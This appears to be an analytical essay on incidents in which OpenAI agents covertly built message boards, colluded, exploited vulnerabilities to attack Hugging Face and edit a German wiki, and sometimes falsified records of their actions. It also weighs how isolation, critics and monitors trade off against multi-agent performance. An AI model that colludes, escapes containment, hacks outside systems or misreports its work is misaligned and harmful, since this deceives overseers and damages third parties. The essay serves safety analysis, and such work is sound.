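Wijk and colleagues began with selected transcripts that turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later gave them a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. To check coverage, the researchers tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to their senders. They identified the likely sender of 99 and the exact action behind 93. They estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. Agents also exchanged some information elsewhere, though probably much less.

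The transcripts are not fully reliable, because agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of them. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could easily have missed a subtler one. The investigators also relied on AI agents for most of the analysis.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and it could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model themselves, and their agreement excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. The evidence about training therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people explain the incident.

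The transcripts also came mainly from agents that had used the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. The others may never have found it, or may have had no reason to look because they could solve their tasks. Nearly all the agents on the board at the height of the attack joined in, but the incident doesn't show that nearly all agents would.

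### The earlier case on a public wiki

Agents wrote the 18,000 posts on a German wiki during a different task, in which their internet access was meant to be read-only. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on collusion.wiki, presents Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd's investigation of the posts. The agents had to look up answers to a series of questions, usually five. They had plenty of time for the first question and then a long break, but sometimes only about a minute for each later question. An agent that knew the next question could research it during the break. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so sharing notes was very useful.

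The agents began posting lists of useful links on May 24 and started coordinating on a large scale on June 16. Over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer. The posts contain more than 3,700 different agent names.

Visits from OpenAI's office addresses began on June 21, and the posts almost stopped the next day. The investigators infer that OpenAI intervened. The investigators could read the posts but not the agents' private reasoning, and they think these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

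According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident, which it described as misalignment, only after Reuters reported it. The seriousness of the incident is disputed. Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions* quotes one researcher who considered some of the activity attempted hacking, but OpenAI denied that it was.

### Was this just poor containment?

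A sceptic can explain much of this without assuming that the agents have any special tendency to collude. Agents on the same internal service had built an earlier message board in May, during training. OpenAI acknowledges that they used shared credentials it had given them and did not exploit a vulnerability. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

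Heavy use by agents crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI then rebuilt it, which erased the old messages. It also removed the shared credentials from new jobs. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again on July 8. The agent that started the main board that evening did not know about another that had appeared a few hours earlier. Closing one channel had left others open, and agents found at least two of them separately.

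The security advisory firm IANS takes a similar view in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), emphasising missed warnings and weak monitoring. In the wiki case, the software developer Simon Willison blames a naive assumption in OpenAI's sandbox, the restricted environment where the agents ran. In both cases, OpenAI had declared a boundary that its software did not fully enforce.

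The number of agents made such gaps more dangerous, because isolation can stop almost every agent individually and still fail for the group. Suppose each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to leave messages for the others. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Once there are messages to find, the other agents can join in more easily.

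This explanation is convincing about how the agents were able to communicate, but it is incomplete. Besides using the gap between the two environments, the agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities to reach the internet. The gap also doesn't explain why agents that find each other would cooperate, let alone give up their own tasks to help.

### Impossible tasks and rewards for cheating

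Another explanation is that the agents had no honest way to succeed. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. But these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. This effect is hard to separate from that of impossible tasks, because an agent stops once it solves its task but can use its whole budget exploring its surroundings if the task is impossible. Either way, replacing the broken tasks would probably have kept most of these agents off the board.

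Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating increased during the training runs behind the research model. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program was rewarded after it gained access to the original and copied it. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, especially when the normal tools failed.

In the wiki case, though, the questions had answers, and communicating gave the agents more time and ready-made solutions. So fixing every broken task would still leave agents a reason to communicate whenever sharing answers gives them an advantage.

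### Training agents to work together

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI taught its models to cooperate, and they also did so where it did not want them to. Noam Brown, a researcher who speaks publicly about the company's multi-agent work, described this training in interviews that Understanding AI summarises. OpenAI sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and encourages them to work together towards objectives. Brown said this was very difficult, partly because earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and incoming messages disrupted their reasoning.

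Brown's account, as summarised there, covers only how agents learned to work with assigned partners. OpenAI believes that learning this led them to learn to search for unknown partners too. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels even when the official collaboration tool was switched off, and training reinforced this. In one of the runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, increased sharply.

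The research model had also trained during the weeks when the May message board existed, so it may have learned that such boards are worth looking for. In the wiki case, Willison suggests that training might similarly have taught later agents which site to visit. He presents this as a possibility that OpenAI could confirm.

This explanation accounts best for the agents' readiness to help. They treated messages from strangers as requests from colleagues, and some followed them to their own detriment. A researcher at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training in collaboration could explain why they took assignments from the board. But neither incident includes a comparison with an equally capable model without that training. The agent that started the main board thought of asking for help only after deciding its task was impossible, and a capable model trained alone might have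 had the same idea.

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. It seems right about the causes, since poor containment gave the agents the opportunity, their tasks gave them a motive, and training probably made them more willing to cooperate. The claim that the combination is rare is less convincing, because another large group of OpenAI's agents had done something similar on the wiki weeks earlier while working on ordinary questions.

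The most important question for designers is whether better isolation would have held. We can't tell from these incidents, because in both cases the agents had a usable path around the boundary. The incidents show that agents may find gaps their developers overlooked or failed to close, but not that agents can communicate where no gap exists. Since July, OpenAI has removed the shared service from its research environment and begun adding two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work. These changes address the known gap, but the agents' success in finding new vulnerabilities is a reason to test such barriers rather than assume they work.

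### A comparison that could separate the explanations

An experiment could run the same models on the same tasks under three conditions. In the first, the isolation has a deliberate leak that most agents could notice. In the second, testers have tried every route they can think of to pass a marker between environments, and have closed the ones that worked. In the third, agents have an open channel that people monitor, as DeepMind's researchers recommend. The "internet" and any outside companies would be simulated, so a successful attack would harm nobody.

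Each explanation makes different predictions.

| Main cause | Leaky isolation | Verified isolation | Open, monitored channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor containment | Agents use the leak | Agents rarely search for others | Agents use the channel they have |
| Impossible tasks | Agents cheat together, mainly on impossible tasks | Agents try to cheat alone on impossible tasks | Agents discuss cheating in the open |
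| Training to collaborate | Agents contact each other on solvable tasks too | Agents keep searching for others | Agents cooperate readily, whatever the task |

Under verified isolation, the experimenters should count attempts to find other agents as well as successes. A group may never make contact because the barriers work or because the agents aren't trying, and only counting attempts can distinguish the two. In the open condition, the experimenters should also look for hidden channels. If agents still build them, the argument for offering a legitimate channel is much weaker.

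To separate the effects of motive and training, the experimenters would run each of the three conditions with solvable and impossible tasks, and with models that had and had not been trained to collaborate. Running 20 groups of 100 agents for each of the 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations would need 24,000 agents, which is within the "tens of thousands" that OpenAI launched in July.

The groups have to be separate because agents that share a board influence each other, so the 700 attackers in July were closer to one observation than to 700. Even if none of the 80 groups under verified isolation made contact, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That might be acceptable for groups solving mathematics problems, but not for agents with hacking skills and a possible route to the internet.

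The open condition also changes what a test measures, because a score on ExploitGym no longer shows what one agent can do if agents can share answers. The experimenters would have to score whole groups or give every agent a different task. So a company that needs to measure individual ability cannot simply replace isolation with an open channel.

OpenAI has run a related test that changed the agents' instructions and surrounding software rather than their isolation. In preliminary results, switching to the setup used for Codex, its commercial coding agent, cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of the original level. This suggests that the bare research setup contributed to the incident. But a hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and only one agent was needed to start the message board.

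## What do these restrictions cost in performance?

OpenAI wanted its agents to work alone, so it lost nothing useful when it removed the service they had turned into a message board. But when a developer wants agents to cooperate, a limit that stops them from conspiring may also stop them from helping each other. A developer that expects a large loss in performance will probably either not adopt separate roles or restricted channels, or drop them once a competitor does well without them.

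### The case for letting agents organise themselves

In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 Latent Space interview, Noam Brown of OpenAI compared the AI systems of the time to cavemen because they worked in isolation, without a civilisation to draw on. According to Understanding AI, he had long considered the field of multi-agent AI somewhat misguided because its methods needed too much handholding and would not scale naturally. A fixed hierarchy of proposers and critics seems open to the same objection. OpenAI's newer agents create their own structures to suit the task, though the training behind this may also have contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

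In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, says he was wrong to expect that groups of agents would need careful construction, much like a company. He says AI can learn to organise work too. He cites the "bitter lesson", the repeated experience that more computing power and better machine learning beat elaborate rules designed by people. If he is right, a communication graph that helps this year's agents may hold back next year's. But the bitter lesson is about performance, and restrictions can be worth keeping for safety even if they don't improve performance, just as a company pays for an audit to catch fraud even if it makes nobody more productive.

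The most impressive example of a large swarm is OpenAI's work in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. Whether this can happen was a long-standing question with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other, and the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. According to the company's post, which Willison quotes, they took 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

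If 10,000 agents worked throughout, each sent a message about every 20 minutes and wrote roughly 48,000 tokens for every message it sent. Unless the messages were very long, the agents probably did most of their work alone. The 130 billion tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison used for a similar estimate. OpenAI used a different, unreleased model, but its executives also put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

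This shows that a huge group can do exceptional work, but not that the group had to be huge or unrestricted. Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, and that OpenAI had not checked because such runs are so expensive. He gave most of the credit to the model and less than 10% to the multi-agent approach. OpenAI also restricted the agents somewhat by monitoring them, isolating them and splitting them into groups.

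Understanding AI describes research from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley that gives stronger evidence for using teams. On some tests, teams scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and only a team completed one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress. However, this evidence compares teams with single agents, so it doesn't show whether a team performs worse when its critics are separate.

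### More agents mostly buy speed

Anthropic tested groups of agents of different sizes for the system card (the safety and performance document) published with Claude Opus 5.5. Performance improved most between one agent and ten. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, describes this trade-off with a parameter from economics, λ. In the usual formula, *N* agents work *N*^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, doubling the number of agents halves the time. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol. At those values, 100 agents would be 10 to 25 times as fast as one but would use four to ten times as much total work.

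If the same range applied to the Navier–Stokes run, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of just under four, but would have used only about a third to a half as much computing. The delay matters in a race for a prize, but many companies would accept it for a group of agents that is easier to monitor.

Ramez Naam, a futurist, is more pessimistic about large groups. In an essay on whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves, he argues that adding parallel agents solves many problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable. He distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. If output grows as the input to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times the input. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in input adds the same amount, such as five more points on a test. Naam thinks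 the clearest evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse.

By one of Naam's figures, token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This implies that experiments grew as about the 0.1 power of token use, since 124^0.1 ≈ 1.6. But a shortage of computers for experiments could produce the same result, and the figure doesn't show whether the experiments got better. It also tracks tokens rather than the number of agents working together. Naam admits that he would like more experimental data.

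If he is broadly right, developers give up little performance by keeping groups small. A group of ten is also much easier to separate into roles and audit than a group of 10,000. His argument has less bearing on how freely those ten should communicate.

### When one agent does better than a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and the system combined their results. In centralised teams, they worked through an orchestrator. In decentralised teams, they messaged each other directly, and hybrid teams used both an orchestrator and direct messages. The researchers tested 260 combinations of design, model and task, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same.

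| Task | Team design | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so a 70% fall would take a success rate of 50% down to 15%. The difference comes mainly from whether agents can do parts of the task separately. One agent can read company filings while another reads the news, but each step of a plan depends on the previous ones. Every time an agent hands work to another, it has to compress what it knows into a message. Splitting a fixed token budget across a team also leaves each agent fewer tokens to think with.

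In one study, teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which suggests that a strong proposer gains less from being split into several roles. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in results. The study also predates the newest agents trained to collaborate.

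Giving agents more freedom did not reliably improve performance. Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied by 17.2 in the independent design, where nobody checked the work before the system combined it, and by 4.4 in the centralised design, where the orchestrator checked it first. On financial tasks, this restriction improved both accuracy and control over errors. But these were ordinary mistakes, and an orchestrator that catches them might not catch deliberate deception.

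A hierarchy has this effect only if the software enforces it. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes a company that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed with agents. He named one as chief executive in its instructions, but the software gave it no control over the others. When he asked the agents about their weekend and logged off, they kept planning a hike until they had used up $30 of prepaid credits. He later limited their speaking turns, and they often used those turns for compliments.

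James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had better results with a team of agents that included a coordinator and a critic that looked for mistakes. The agents designed proteins to target variants of the COVID-19 virus, and simple laboratory tests confirmed that two of the proteins were promising. This shows that a team with a critic can do useful work, but not how much the critic contributed.

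### The flag-guessing experiment

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), from NTT Research and Harvard, tested how group size affects what agents come to believe. Each agent saw a small piece of a hidden national flag and guessed the country. A piece might show only a red stripe, which fits many flags, or a distinctive emblem. In the main version, one agent at a time sent its guess to another, which could then revise its own.

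Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o agents were most accurate with 16 agents. Small groups more often agreed on a wrong answer, and large groups more often split between answers. In one game with the French flag, a group of four did not have enough decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has vertical red and white stripes.

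The split may be safer than a unanimous wrong answer, because an operator who sees half the agents say France and half say Peru knows that something is wrong. A developer who wants the most accurate answer could therefore choose a different group size from one who wants errors to be visible.

The group size of 16 is unlikely to apply elsewhere. Each agent remembered at most eight messages, so it could recall messages from at most about half of the others in a group of 16, but only about an eighth in a group of 64. Larger memories might let larger groups agree. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed swarms from their game.

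When all agents could see each other's current guesses, better instructions on how to weigh them raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, encouraging them too strongly to rely on each other reduced accuracy. Mixed teams of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams using either model alone, apparently because the two models made different mistakes. Drexler recommends diversity among agents for safety, and this is a rare case in which one of his safety recommendations also improved performance.

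### Critics that lack the decisive fact

Information control hurts performance in a more specific way. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a test of 65 decisions in which each agent holds part of the evidence. In one of them, four agents choose where to send people during an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that people can reach it by a bridge. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one of the others knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents can rule out the bridge only by combining these two facts.

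Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The agents in the groups could communicate freely and had no reason to deceive each other, but they tended to discuss what everyone already knew and to agree too early.

Larger groups usually did worse. Accuracy fell from 51% with three agents to 2% with seven, though most group sizes had only five to seven tasks. One reason is that more agents have to share what they know. If a group needs every agent's private fact, and each agent mentions its own with probability 0.8, the chance that all the facts are shared is 0.8⁴, or 41%, with four agents and 0.8⁷, or 21%, with seven.

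Li and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Structured exchange, then a vote | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts first | 93% | 98% |

So the agents could reason well with the evidence once they had it. In the structured exchange, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two important facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarised the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. This exchange, a form of compulsory criticism, greatly improved the decisions. However, *Consilience* (2026) points out that fixed turn-taking cannot adapt to a discussion, while an orchestrator left free to direct one may do so unreliably.

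Designers can deliberately create this problem by separating critics from proposers. Suppose a coding agent proposes deleting a permission check because another service performs the same check. A different agent has information that the company will switch that service off next month. A critic that sees only the code and its tests may approve the deletion, because the files are consistent. The separation keeps the critic from adopting the proposer's reasoning, but it also keeps out the information about the planned shutdown, and nothing the critic sees indicates that it should ask.

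Drexler's rule that each system should receive the information relevant to its task does not solve this problem, because someone has to know in advance what is relevant. For example, the water level is relevant only to someone who also knows about the dam.

Separating facts from arguments would help. The system could give the critic the specifications, the plans for other services and the test results, but withhold the proposer's explanation, identity and verdict. Where possible, ordinary software rather than the proposer should deliver these records, because a dishonest proposer could leave out a damaging one. Li and colleagues' agents were honest and had only a few facts each. But a real project may have thousands of files, too many to show every critic, and wider access makes leaks and collusion easier. A critic therefore needs a way to request more records, with software logging each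 request.

Simply telling an agent to disagree is less reliable. On three of the tasks, making one of four GPT-4.1 agents adversarial raised accuracy from 23% to 49%. The same change cut accuracy from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, because it disrupted their coordination, which had been working well.

### How well agents work as peers

Anthropic found the same weakness in newer models, and only Mythos 5 did well when each agent held different facts. In a related test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

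Agents therefore trust a liar too much and a lone honest witness too little. Anthropic points out that making them more or less sceptical fixes one mistake but worsens the other. A critic trained to distrust everything might reject the one message that mentions the dam.

In Anthropic's fantasy games, groups of peer agents merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes as they grew from 10 to 80 agents. A group of 80 running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 changes and one running on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of their changes.

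Requiring the Opus 4.8 agents to work on separate files would barely have restricted them, because they had already divided the work that way. The same rule might hold back Sonnet 5. Brown's concern about fixed structure therefore matters more as models learn to collaborate, although merging more code did not make any of these games good.

In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, the free swarm found far more than the independent agents, which were each confined to assigned code. But restricting where agents looked was still useful, because the swarm missed nine of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found.

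Cutting off communication can also reduce performance. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, and when the agents had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on a protocol. A software-enforced limit on requests would also have prevented the flood, without letting the agents talk.

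### What critics cost in computing and delay

Checks by ordinary software are cheap, while critics that have to read and reason can be expensive. The table lists the main measurements.

| Control | Extra computing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent's rules on tool use | About a third more tokens, mostly for managing memory | 3 to 6 milliseconds per check |
| ChannelGuard's message screening | A small language model | About 5 milliseconds per check |
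| A model scoring each worker's output five times | 45% more tokens with GPT-5, about 160% more with Qwen | Not measured separately |
| A signed record of every action | Negligible | Negligible |
| Formal check of the Navier–Stokes proof | A separate run of GPT-6 Astra | 17 hours, after 88 hours of work |

The percentages for the scoring model come from its share of all tokens. The proof check added about a fifth to the total time, including translating the proof into Lean. That is a modest increase for near certainty, but few other fields have a checker as reliable. Several critics can read a proposal at the same time, so adding more raises the bill faster than the delay. Waiting for a person takes far longer than any software check, and wrongly blocked proposals add to the queue.

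Laws and colleagues found that one malicious agent could make an unprotected group use up to 7.7 times as many tokens and take up to 3.2 times as long. A company that compares a restricted system with an unrestricted one only when nothing goes wrong will therefore overestimate how much the restrictions reduce performance.

Few studies have measured safety and performance on the same system. Laws and colleagues measured accuracy, cost and the detection of attacks, while Kim and colleagues measured success and the spread of ordinary errors. SEAgent and ChannelGuard were tested on both attacks and normal tasks, but SEAgent's security rules were off in its larger multi-agent performance tests. Liu and colleagues had the most favourable result. They paired workers that had unequal information, which made successful attacks rare with almost no effect on legitimate work.

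None of these experiments tested whether a full design like Drexler's, with competing proposers, independent critics and a sparse communication graph, prevents collusion without losing too much performance. To find out, a developer could give an unrestricted swarm and a separated group the same model, token budget and deadline, plant faults and opportunities to cheat, and record how much good work each group finished and how much bad work it let through.
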